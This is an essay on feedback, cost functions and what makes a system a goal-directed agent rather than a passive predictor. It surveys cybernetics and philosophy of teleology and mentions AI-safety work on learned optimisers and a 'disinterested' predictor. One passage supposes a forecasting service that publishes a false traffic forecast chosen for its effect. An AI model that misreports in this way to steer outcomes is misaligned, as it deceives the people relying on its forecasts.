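# What makes a system in a feedback loop a goal-directed agent and not a passive predictor

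## What are feedback loops, cost functions, predictors and agents?

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change its environment, and that change affects the system's later inputs. For example, a thermostat turns up a heater, which warms the room and changes the thermostat's reading. A foraging animal is also in a loop, as is a traffic service whose forecasts drivers act on, or a language model that runs a program and takes in the result. Most people would call the animal an agent, a system that acts on its environment in pursuit of goals, while hardly anyone would call a barometer one. The other cases fall in between, and philosophers, engineers and computer scientists have argued over such cases at least since *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tied purpose to feedback.

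Much of the argument depends on the feedback loop and on a cost function. A cost function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, where lower is better. Reward and utility are the same idea with the sign reversed.

### Open and closed loops

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control-engineering textbook, describes feedback as two or more systems connected so that they influence each other. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle and open when one of them is broken. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because the colour of the bread doesn't affect the heating element.

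A flush toilet has a feedback loop that uses a float to control the water level in its tank. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, explains that the float sinks when the water level drops and opens a valve, then rises with the incoming water and shuts the valve again. This is negative feedback, in which the output acts to reduce the difference between a measured value and a reference value (or "set point"). That difference is called the error signal. In the tank, the reference value is the water level at which the valve closes, and a plumber can change it by moving the float along its arm. Positive feedback enlarges whatever change set it off. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound, repeating the cycle until the speaker howls.

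### A thermostat in numbers

Most household thermostats simply switch a heater fully on or off. A thermostat that heats in proportion to the error signal is easier to calculate with. Suppose the air outside is at 5 degrees and the reference value is 20. At each step the room, at temperature T, loses a tenth of its difference from the outside air and gains k times the error:

next T = T + 0.1 × (5 − T) + k × (20 − T)

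The number k sets how strongly the device reacts. With k = 0.4, a room at 10 degrees loses 0.5 degrees and gains 4 in the first step, which brings it to 13.5. The next two steps bring it to 15.25 and then to about 16.1, and it eventually settles at 17.

The room never reaches 20 degrees. At 20 the error is zero, so the heater would give no heat, while the room would still lose 1.5 degrees a step. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* explains that in an oven, some difference has to remain to keep the heater supplying power. The room settles at 17 degrees, where the heater adds 1.2 degrees a step and the room loses 1.2. A larger k shrinks the remaining error, which equals 1.5 / (0.1 + k), but doesn't remove it. With k = 0.9, the room settles at 18.5 in a single step. To remove the error, engineers add a second term that accumulates past error and keeps changing the heat until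 the error is zero.

Raising k further, to 2, makes the temperature swing more and more widely, from 10 degrees to 29.5, then to about 8, 31.6 and 5.7. Each correction is in the right direction but too large, and each swing is a tenth bigger than the one before. Whatever the starting temperature, the room settles only if k is below 1.9. This arithmetic assumes a device that can cool as well as heat. A real heater can only add heat, as the University of Exeter page notes, so its swings would stay bounded. Still, the example shows that negative feedback does not guarantee that the error will shrink.

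When k is moderate, the feedback loop protects the room against unexpected changes. Suppose the air outside drops from 5 degrees to 0. With k = 0.9, the room cools from 18.5 degrees to 18. An open-loop heater that adds a constant 1.35 degrees per step, exactly enough to hold the room at 18.5 when it was 5 degrees outside, lets the room cool to 13.5.

### Where the cost function sits

We can score the room's temperature T by the cost (20 − T)². Starting from 10 degrees with k = 0.4, the cost falls from 100 to 42, 23, 15 and on towards 9. Without heating, the room would settle at 5 degrees, a cost of 225. The thermostat does well by this measure, and it is natural to describe it as minimising the cost.

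But nothing in the thermostat represents that cost. It multiplies the error by 0.4, without squaring anything or comparing one amount of heating with another. If the room starts at 20 degrees, the thermostat lets it cool to 17, and the cost rises from 0 to 9. A system that chose its heating to minimise the cost would have added 1.5 and kept the room at 20.

A thermostat can still be related to a cost function, which can exist in at least three places. One is the designer's mind. An engineer who wants a comfortable room prefers some outcomes to others, perhaps without ever writing the preference down. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself runs no search.

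A cost function can also be part of a training process. Suppose the engineer writes a program to choose k. The program simulates the room for twenty steps with k set to 0.4, 0.9 and 2, adds up the cost of each run, and keeps the value with the lowest total. From a start at 10 degrees, the totals are about 238, 45 and 22,000, leaving out the starting cost, so the program keeps 0.9. The engineer then builds the thermostat with 0.9 in it but without the cost function. Hubinger and colleagues observe the same of trained neural networks, whose outputs no longer depend on the training objective once training ends.

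The third place a cost function can be is inside the running system. For example, a planning controller has a model of the room. At each step it tries out many amounts of heat in the model, calculates the cost of each predicted temperature, and applies the amount with the lowest cost. When the room is at 10 degrees, it applies 10.5 units of heat, which brings the room to 20, and from then on it applies 1.5 units at each step. Because the controller uses the cost function at every step, adding a fuel term equal to the square of the heat used lowers the first amount from 10.5 to 5.25 without anyone redesigning a rule.

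In this room, the planner behaves exactly like a plain thermostat. Under the original cost, it always picks a heat of 0.9 × (20 − T) + 1.5, and a thermostat with k = 0.9 and a constant extra heat of 1.5 would do the same. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches among options for those that score well on an objective it represents, so whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and not on its inputs and outputs.

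The designer's preferences can also differ from the function in the machine, and sometimes they should. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gives an example from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. A simulated bird hunts for worms in a small grid of corridors and can't see a worm until it stands on it. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. When the bird was rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about one every 116,000 steps, far worse than moving at random, which got it one roughly every 170 steps. The researchers then searched for a better reward, and the best they found gave most of its weight to actions the bird had not tried lately and only a little to eating. With that reward, the bird ate a worm about every 13 steps.

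An external cost function is one that something outside the system chooses, computes or applies. The bird's reward is external in origin because the researchers chose it, even though it is inside the running system and the bird plans with it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, instead counts the computation of reward as external to the agent even when it takes place inside the same body, because the reward defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

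### Two forecasters

A passive predictor outputs forecasts and does not select them for their effects on what it forecasts. The easy case is a weather office that gives the chance of rain tomorrow. People take umbrellas or don't, and the rain falls regardless. The office may well have a cost function, since it can score its forecasts by their squared error and adjust its model to bring the score down. What it lacks is a loop through the thing it predicts. The toilet tank is the reverse, a loop with no cost function inside. (Even for weather, the case is clean only over short periods. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions climate forecasts, which shape policies that affect later weather.)

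Traffic forecasts can change the traffic they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a service that predicts light traffic on a route, after which drivers switch to the route and fill it. Forecasts can also help make themselves true. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to click on it.

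Suppose that when the service publishes a delay of p minutes, drivers react so that the actual delay is 30 − p. Publishing 10 produces a delay of 20, and publishing 20 produces a delay of 10. Only a forecast of 15 minutes comes true. A service that publishes 15 affects the delay, and may have had to calculate that effect to forecast correctly, but it has not used the effect to bring about a delay that it or anyone else prefers. Now suppose that the operator wants a clear road, and the service publishes 25, which reduces the delay to 5. The service chose this false forecast for its effect on the delay.

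The weather office is passive because it has no influence on the rain, while the service that publishes 15 has influence on the delay but doesn't use it. These two conditions are easy to confuse, and an outside observer can see only the first. The service would have published the same number if its operator had wanted a delay of exactly 15 minutes.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to build an AI system on this distinction. Their predictor would forecast the effects of its own answers much as it forecasts anything else, but its training would never favour one version of the predictor over another because of the effects of its answers. They call such a predictor disinterested. A mathematical argument supports the design, but it relies on assumptions about how training behaves. The argument also covers only the predictor,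 so an engineer could still build it into a larger system that pursues goals.

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

Whether any of these systems is an agent depends partly on how the word is defined, and definitions vary. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI systems that act with some independence, reports that no definition has wide acceptance and does not choose one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes several older definitions that differ widely. Russell and Norvig (1995) defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes the thermostat. Franklin and Graesser (1996) required a system to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda" and so as to affect what it senses in future. The second condition describes a feedback loop, but it is harder to say what makes an agenda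 the system's own. In reinforcement learning, the term implies even less. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses "agent" where engineers write "controller" because more readers will understand it.

Defining these terms leaves open the substantive question of which conditions are necessary or sufficient for agency. A condition is necessary if nothing can be an agent without it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is an agent. For example, oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient.

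The planning controller gives some reason to doubt that a closed loop is necessary for agency. Suppose it measures the room once, at 10 degrees, computes a heating schedule of 10.5 followed by 1.5 at every later step, and carries out the schedule with its sensor unplugged. The room reaches 20 and stays there as long as the outside temperature doesn't change. The controller gets no feedback during the run, but it chose the schedule for the outcome it would produce, and the thermostat doesn't choose its actions that way. Someone who thinks the loop is necessary could reply that the schedule fails on the first cold night (with the outside air at 0, the room falls to 15), or that the controller's model of the room must itself have come from earlier acting and measuring.

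If a closed loop is sufficient for agency, a toilet tank is an agent. Some people accept this and call it a very small one. *A Matter of Time* (2026) rejects the return to a preferred state as a sufficient condition because it is too permissive. If an observer only has to identify such a state, the concept of agency excludes very little.

Suppose a feedback loop with an external cost function is enough to make a system an agent, and consider two thermostats, both with k = 0.9. An engineer tuned one by minimizing (20 − T)², while the other has the same k because somebody misread a dial. The first is then an agent and the second is not, although they behave identically in identical rooms and differ only in their history. History may be a reasonable criterion, since people do say that hearts are for pumping blood because of how hearts came about. Anyone who finds this hard to accept will want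 the running system to use the cost function. They will then have to decide whether the planning controller is an agent, since it uses its cost function at every step but got it from an engineer.

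## Does negative feedback make a system purposeful?

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. Because a shell takes time to reach a plane, the device had to use tracking data to predict where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed, but that it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, with the distance between the plane and the exploding shells as the gap to reduce. Wiener and Bigelow then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to apply the idea to machines, animals and people. Their 1943 paper became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

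### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in an object that an outsider can detect. They propose to study it through inputs and outputs alone, ignoring what the object is made of and how its parts work together. Many of the later problems with their account come from this behaviourist method.

They first divide behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which uses the energy of moving air. ("Passive" in this sense has nothing to do with passive predictors.)

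"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Not every machine qualifies. A roulette wheel is built to have no preferred outcome. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't work towards any particular final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to how the gun works. The paper does call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful.

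Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. A homing torpedo keeps correcting its course using signals from the target. A snake's strike at a frog also has a goal, but the snake probably can't correct it on the way, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

Some behaviour with feedback is predictive and some is not. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. This is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow or a sling is of a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues, who drew these distinctions, suspected that people differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

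This scheme treats prediction as a refinement of purposeful behaviour. Some goal-seekers predict because it helps them catch things. The classification has no place for a system that predicts something without pursuing it, such as a weather office forecasting rain. The anti-aircraft predictor is an awkward case for the same reason, because on its own it only forecast the position of a plane. The purposeful system was the larger one that included the gun and somebody who wanted to hit the plane.

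### Teleology as feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve "teleological" for behaviour that uses feedback, and by the end of the paper they treat it as synonymous with "controlled by negative feedback". Scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, largely because it seemed to let a later event cause an earlier one. If a torpedo turns left in order to hit a ship, the hit appears to explain the turn, although it hasn't happened yet and may never happen. Feedback removes this puzzle because the torpedo turns in response to the difference between its present heading and the present direction of the signal.

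The paper also offers medical evidence. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) quotes Wiener's recollection of asking Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was such a condition, called purpose tremor, which often followed injury to the cerebellum. A patient with a damaged cerebellum may look normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, their hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears their mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects does the same, as the thermostat with k = 2 did. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

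This is decent evidence that people steer their hands by feedback. It is weaker evidence that purpose consists in feedback, because the patient plainly means to drink, however badly the loop is working. Rosenblueth and colleagues also appeal to more than feedback when they defend the idea of purpose. They call it a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation, that people picking up a glass choose a purpose and not a set of muscle contractions. That is a claim about what goes on inside a person, which their method was supposed to leave out.

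The classification in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" doesn't imply that feedback is sufficient for purpose, because it uses feedback only to divide behaviour that already counts as purposeful. A system could have negative feedback but no purpose, and belong elsewhere in the classification. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also equates "teleological" with "controlled by negative feedback". Since all teleological behaviour is purposeful, it follows that feedback is sufficient for purpose. The paper also asserts that feedback is necessary: "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." This seems to conflict with its example of a snake's strike, which is purposeful but isn't guided by feedback once it has started. Nahas suggests that the word "feedback" changes meaning, so that purpose requires only a single signal from the goal at the start, while teleological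 behaviour requires signals throughout.

### Broken clocks and driverless cars

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the 1943 paper in detail in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that its definition of behaviour covers a motionless object with other things moving around it, such as a rock in a stream, and complained that the paper left "correlation" undefined. Two of his counterexamples, which Nahas retells, are stronger objections. A roulette wheel with a weight added tends to a definite final condition, and the hands of a clock that breaks down at midnight on the first of January come to rest in a definite relation to an event, so both machines count as purposeful under the 1943 definition.

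Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. They accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful and put it, along with the compass needle, in a new category of passive purposeful behaviour that the 1943 scheme did not have. Their position is consistent, but it makes purpose commonplace, because a great many things settle reliably in one place.

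Neither counterexample refutes the claim that feedback is sufficient for purpose. The clock receives no signal of how far it is from midnight, and its mechanism does nothing to reduce the distance. It does refute the definition of purpose as reaching a final condition, but someone who thinks purpose is feedback doesn't need that definition. The rock in the stream matters even less, since a tighter definition of behaviour would exclude it.

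In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also gave the example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They thought it made no difference to the analysis whether the driver was a human being or a mechanism with sense organs and controls, since a purpose had to be "recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from any study of what was acting. This argument has some force, because the man can tell that the car is after him without knowing who or what is driving.

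In his rejoinder, also from 1950, Taylor observed that people can know their own purposes without watching their behaviour. If that is right, behaviour is evidence of a purpose, and often the only evidence other people have, but it is not the purpose itself. Taylor also proposed that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires some future state of affairs and acts in a way it believes will bring that state about.

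If purpose requires desire and belief, feedback alone is not enough, so the objection applies to the sufficiency claim as well as the method. But Taylor allowed both desire and belief to be unconscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If belief requires so little, Taylor needs a further reason to deny that a thermostat tacitly believes that the heater warms the room, and the fact that it is made of metal is not obviously such a reason.

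Taylor also argued that people can't identify a machine's goal without implicitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo usually destroys both the ship and itself, but nobody says it was trying to destroy itself. One explanation is that everybody knows the navy wanted to destroy the ship. The philosopher Hans Jonas later objected, similarly, that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out.

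Taylor noted that the idea was not new. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed nearly the same thesis in 1917, using a thermostat and a steam-engine governor as examples, and had doubted it. As Nahas reports the argument, Perry granted that such a device responds to each change in a way that keeps the outcome constant, but he saw no sense in adding that it responds for the sake of the outcome. He thought that description becomes appropriate when an animal learns. The animal tries one action after another, a standing drive determines what counts as success, and the animal adopts the action that works because it works.

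Perry's objection seems to me stronger than anything in Taylor's first paper, because Perry grants the whole feedback loop and still finds something missing. The objection also applies to the tuned thermostat, which selects nothing itself, although the tuning program selected k for its results.

### Pins, grails and the wrong mouse

In the 1943 paper, a goal involves another object or event, and feedback consists of signals from the goal. Both ideas seem to require that the goal exists. Perry had already considered someone hunting for a pin where there is no pin, and Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of science, raised this problem against the cyberneticians in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). The hunt is as purposeful as any other, but no pin is sending signals, and the searcher will never reach a final condition that involves one.

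An engineer can answer by locating the goal in the reference value. A thermostat set to 20 degrees still has an error signal if the room settles at 17 and never reaches 20. Likewise, a person can compare an empty hand with the thought of a pin in it. Nahas mentions the parallel idea that King Arthur's knights had a representation of the Grail in their nervous systems, which could guide their search whether or not the Grail existed.

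A system that misses its goal is therefore a problem for the behaviourist method, which infers goals from outward behaviour, but not for the feedback account of purpose. The dial that sets a thermostat's goal is part of the machine. Someone who can see only the temperature will watch the room settle at 17 degrees and naturally conclude that 17 is the goal, even if the dial is set to a different temperature.

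Cases where a system simply fails to reach its goal are easier to handle. A torpedo that misses never reaches the final condition, but it was still aimed at the ship. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes a family of theories, inspired by cybernetics, on which a system is goal-directed if it tends to seek or maintain a goal, so a single miss doesn't disqualify it.

Scheffler's other difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A cat that catches a mouse has also reached a spot beside the wall, obtained its supper and rid the household of a pest. Each of these is a final condition in which the cat stands in a definite relation to something else. Experiments can narrow the list. If the mouse runs somewhere else and the cat follows, the spot by the wall was not the goal. Outcomes that nearly always occur together, such as catching the mouse and ridding the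 house of it, are harder to separate.

Looking inside a system for a reference value, as before, only partly settles whether the system is purposeful. A thermostat compares its dial setting with the reading of a sensor, which measures the temperature in only one small part of the room. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the room will go cold while the error signal stays near zero. We could say that the thermostat aims at a warm room and failed because the candle distorted its reading, or equally well that its goal was a certain sensor reading all along and the candle supplied it. The feedback loop is the same under both descriptions.

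This bears on sufficiency, because if a loop were all that a system needed to have a goal, the loop should determine which goal it has. The same difficulty arises with animals. A frog will snap at a small dark pellet as readily as at a fly, and few people infer that frogs have no goals. A defender of feedback could reply that goals are often a little indefinite, in frogs as in thermostats. I find that reply reasonable for the frog, but it gives up some of the precision that Rosenblueth and colleagues hoped to gain by tying teleology to feedback.

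### What counts as feedback?

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, noted that Taylor and Scheffler had objected mainly to the behaviourist assumptions and the choice of the word "teleological". Both sides of the debate had largely accepted the concept of feedback itself on intuition, and Wimsatt thought it deserved more critical attention.

A room without a thermostat or heater can behave like the room with the k = 0.4 thermostat. Suppose it shares a thin wall with a large hall kept at 20 degrees, and at each step the wall lets through heat equal to 0.4 of the temperature difference. The room then gains exactly as much heat as it did from the heater and again settles at 17 degrees. It also responds to a cold night in the same way, and cooling the hall has the same effect as turning down the dial.

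By a loose definition, the room with the thin wall has negative feedback, because its temperature affects the flow of heat, which in turn reduces a temperature difference. A pendulum coming to rest also has negative feedback by this definition, since the further it swings from the bottom, the harder gravity pulls it back. Bedau uses the pendulum as a clear example of a system without a goal, in contrast to a woodpecker hunting for grubs. If the loose definition is right, negative feedback is not sufficient for purpose.

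Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the wall and the pendulum because neither supplies its own energy. But the same rule made the soaring bird passive, and in the 1943 scheme only active behaviour can be purposeful. A bird circling in rising air to gain height would then have no purpose, which can't be right. The 1950 reply relaxed the rule and counted the compass needle as purposeful, though it swings back to north much as a pendulum swings back to the bottom. Under the relaxed rule, a system no longer has to supply its own energy to be purposeful.

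I think it is better to define negative feedback as control by a measurement that is separate from the energy or material it controls. In a thermostat, the sensor's reading controls heat that comes from somewhere else. If you cut the wire to the sensor, the heater can still run, but it no longer responds to the room. In a toilet tank, the float works the valve while the water comes from the mains. The wall has no separate measurement, because the temperature difference that would serve as the error signal also drives the heat through. This definition gives a reasonably definite class of systems and excludes the wall, the pendulum and the compass.

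The narrower definition means giving up the behaviourist method, because the thermostat and the wall produce the same temperatures and can be distinguished only by inspecting their parts. Perry still would not have accepted feedback as sufficient for purpose, because the definition counts a toilet tank as purposeful even though nothing in the tank has ever selected the valve's response for its result. Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff kept the general approach and looked for further conditions that a goal-directed system must meet.

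## What must be added to feedback to get goal-directedness?

A marble pushed to any point on the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, but the marble, like a pendulum, seems to have no goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Anyone who treats a tendency to return to some state as goal-directed has to explain why the marble's return isn't.

The marble and the thermostat are more alike than they look. If someone opens a window for a minute, the room with the k = 0.4 thermostat cools and then returns to 17 degrees, but if the weather turns colder and stays at 0 degrees, the room settles at 16. A pendulum also recovers fully from a gust but hangs a little to one side in a steady wind.

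Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who wrote on the problem from the 1950s to the 1970s, rejected the idea that marbles have goals because he thought it too permissive.

### Plasticity, persistence and independence

Nagel, Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite all tried to define goal-directedness by how a system behaves and how its parts fit together, without mentioning intentions. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out the approach's two central ideas. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. The marble has both properties, and so does a falcon hunting in a field, which finds prey from wherever it starts and changes course when the prey runs.

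Sommerhoff's version, directive correlation, doesn't require a feedback loop. A system's response is directively correlated with its environment if an earlier event influences both and, had that event been different, both would have changed in step and the outcome would still have followed. For example, a frog's position influences both where the frog will be a moment later and where a snake strikes. If the frog had sat further left, the snake would have struck further left and still hit it. Sommerhoff can therefore count the strike as directed even though it is too fast for feedback, which the 1943 account struggled to do.

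But a push on the marble also affects both how far it climbs and how strongly gravity pulls it back. A harder push increases both, and the marble still ends up at the bottom. To exclude such cases, Sommerhoff and then Nagel required the controlling variables to be independent, meaning that within certain limits any value of one can occur with any value of the others.

In a thermostat or a steam engine's governor, the correction matches the disturbance because of how somebody connected the parts, and not because of physical law alone. A marble in a bowl is different, because the bowl's shape and the marble's position fix the force on the marble. A room at 10 degrees is compatible with a heater that gives 0, 4 or 9 units of heat. The thermostat's wiring sets the heat at 4, and if you cut the wire, any amount of heat can go with any temperature. Nagel made the same point about the governor,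 whose arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If someone unhitches it from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed.

Bedau tests several readings of this requirement. If it calls for only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because air temperature changes the length of the band independently of gravity. If it calls for two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it. If the restoring forces must be coordinated, the requirement excludes too much, including Nagel's favourite example, the system that keeps blood at about 90 per cent water. In that system the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, but each responds to the blood and not to the other.

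Bedau objects to Nagel's own reading on the grounds that the marble's return also depends on structure, since it stops if you break the bowl. This objection seems weaker than the other counterexamples. Unhitching the governor lets the arms' positions vary separately from the engine, whereas breaking the bowl only removes the force that pulls the marble back, without letting that force vary separately from the marble's position. Nagel's requirement does seem to exclude the marble, for much the same reason that the demand for a separate measurement excluded the room with the thin wall.

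The Earth's climate is a harder case. Volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air, and rock weathering removes it, faster when the climate is warmer. The amount in the air rises or falls until weathering removes the gas as fast as volcanoes add it. In the simplest model, this happens at only one temperature, so over hundreds of thousands of years the planet returns to that temperature even if the sun grows brighter. No physical law by itself ties the sun's brightness to the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In this model, the planet is plastic and persistent, has independent variables, and corrects a lasting disturbance completely, unlike the thermostat with k = 0.4. Yet few people would say that it has the goal of staying at that temperature.

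Bedau thinks that value is missing from such systems. If a creature kept its balance using a marble-like body in a bowl-like organ, the body would move just as a marble in a bowl does, but its return to the bottom would be good for the creature, making it part of a goal-directed system. Bedau limits this to beneficiaries with interests of their own. A plant and the whirlpool in a draining bath both need water, but only the plant can be better or worse off. A goal-directed system need not do any good, provided that an appropriate person believed or intended that it would. A thermostat still running in an abandoned house would then have a goal only because somebody once wanted the house warm.

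### Behaviour that occurs because of its effects

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that behaviour is directed at an outcome if it tends to bring the outcome about and occurs because it tends to do so. Rock weathering fails the second condition because warm rain would dissolve rock whether or not this cooled the planet. The account works best for learning. A rat that has found food by pressing a lever presses it again because pressing tends to produce food. This is close to what Ralph Barton Perry had found missing from the thermostat in 1917.

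But the "because" can refer to different histories, which don't always favour the same goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that swim up and down over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the plankton move so as to keep the light around them fairly constant. Wright thought this benefited them by keeping their oxygen supply constant, while Okasha considers it more likely that it helps them avoid predators. In both explanations, the benefit comes from something that accompanies constant light, not from the light itself. The goal therefore looks like oxygen or safety if "because" refers to evolution, but like constant light if it refers to what steers a plankton today. Wright called constant light the behaviour's goal and the benefit its function.

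Wright also gave a similar account of functions, and a counterexample that Christopher Boorse raised against it in 1976 is also a problem for Wright's account of goal-directedness. A scientist notices a break in a hose carrying poisonous gas but passes out before he can mend it. The leak continues because it tends to keep him unconscious, but nobody thinks keeping him unconscious is the leak's goal. Wright's defenders could reply that goal-directedness also requires a process that tries alternatives and keeps the ones that work, which the rat has and the leak lacks.

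The thermostat lacks it as well. An engineer connected the thermostat to a heater because heaters warm rooms. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would run the cooler harder as the room got colder, and nothing in it would ever correct the mistake.

### A goal inside the system

A cat may crouch at a mousehole all afternoon without a mouse appearing. Wright can appeal to earlier occasions when crouching worked, but Nagel and Braithwaite have more difficulty with this case, because the cat's behaviour this afternoon brings about nothing. They could say that if a mouse appeared, the cat would catch it. Tugby's counterexample is an owner who would offer the cat some salmon at the very moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it was waiting for one until that moment. Adding "unless something prevents it" makes the claim true of anything. Tugby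 suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property of the cat, as fragility is of a glass. On this view, the property explains what the cat would do but doesn't consist in what it would do.

In *Teleology* (1976), Andrew Woodfield argued that the goal is inside the system. On his account, goal-directed behaviour in the core sense comes from wanting an outcome, and in a broader sense from any inner state sufficiently like wanting. This deals with the missing mouse and the missing pin in the same way. Okasha regards some form of this view as the most promising account of real goal-directedness. The view also fits people, who are not very persistent and often give up or change their minds when something gets in their way.

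Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is clearly goal-directed, yet nothing in the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire. Okasha agrees that growth is not much like pursuing a goal, but is less sure that the two belong in the same category. Biologists learn nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream by studying how a tadpole becomes a frog, so goal-directed processes may not form a single natural kind.

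Nagel had a second reason for avoiding inner states. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved program encodes the goal, and Nagel objected that people judge behaviour to be goal-directed without inspecting any program. Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, agreed with Nagel. Okasha replies, much as Taylor did to the cyberneticians, that this confuses the evidence for a goal with the goal itself. Outward behaviour can mislead. For example, spiders of the genus *Portia* take long detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way, and appear to plan the route in advance. Experiments showed that the spider decides where to turn at each moment by a simple rule, using horizontal lines in its field of vision.

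Whether a thermostat has an inner goal depends on what counts as a representation. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) takes up this question for "directive states", which shape what a system does rather than describe the world. The thermostat's dial works by moving a contact, and the number on it is there for people to read. The heater would behave the same way if the factory had printed the wrong numbers, even though a dial set to 20 in a room at 17 looks like a directive state. A definition that includes the dial will probably also include the float in a toilet tank, and one that requires desires will probably exclude plankton.

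### Direction from a larger structure

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea, unlike Woodfield, locate the source of direction outside the thing it directs. They accept plasticity and persistence as the signs of goal-directedness. Their view, which they call field theory, is that both are possible because the moving thing sits inside a larger structure, a field, that guides it wherever it goes.

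Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle, which takes a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, over stones and through bushes, before other beetles can steal it. It keeps its course by the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea conclude that the beetle's nervous system is necessary but can't provide the guidance, because it contains no information about which way to go. A fixed series of steps stored in the brain would fail the first time the beetle stumbled, much as the planning controller with its sensor unplugged fails on the first cold night.

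The experiment is good evidence that the beetle needs the light to stay on course, but weaker evidence that the light supplies the goal. A beetle could use the same sky to walk steadily towards the pile, so whatever makes it leave instead must come from the beetle.

Field theory also doesn't exclude the marble. Babcock and McShea say that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, with gravity as its field. This revives an old view. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes Nagel's remark that before Newton, people took falling bodies to be heading for their natural places. Nagel concluded that the line between systems with and without goals may partly depend on what people know and assume.

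Babcock and McShea argue that the rock lacks agency, which they define as a thing's control over itself. A swimmer carried out to sea by a current moves in a directed way, but not as an agent. Someone who swims out to get away from noisy children is an agent, because the wants that direct her muscles are structures inside her. Agency grows roughly with the number of levels at which one part of a thing directs smaller parts within it, so a bacterium has a little, a beetle more and a person far more. A hurricane also has some, because its rotation directs the formation of its eye.

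By Babcock and McShea's measure, a bacterium that follows a trail of food has less agency than one wandering aimlessly outside the trail, because the food partly controls the first. They accept this result, noting that the freer bacterium starves. But it means that a creature can gain agency by ceasing to pursue a goal. Most people who ask whether a machine is an agent want to know what it will pursue, which can't be learned from this measure.

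### Success in many environments

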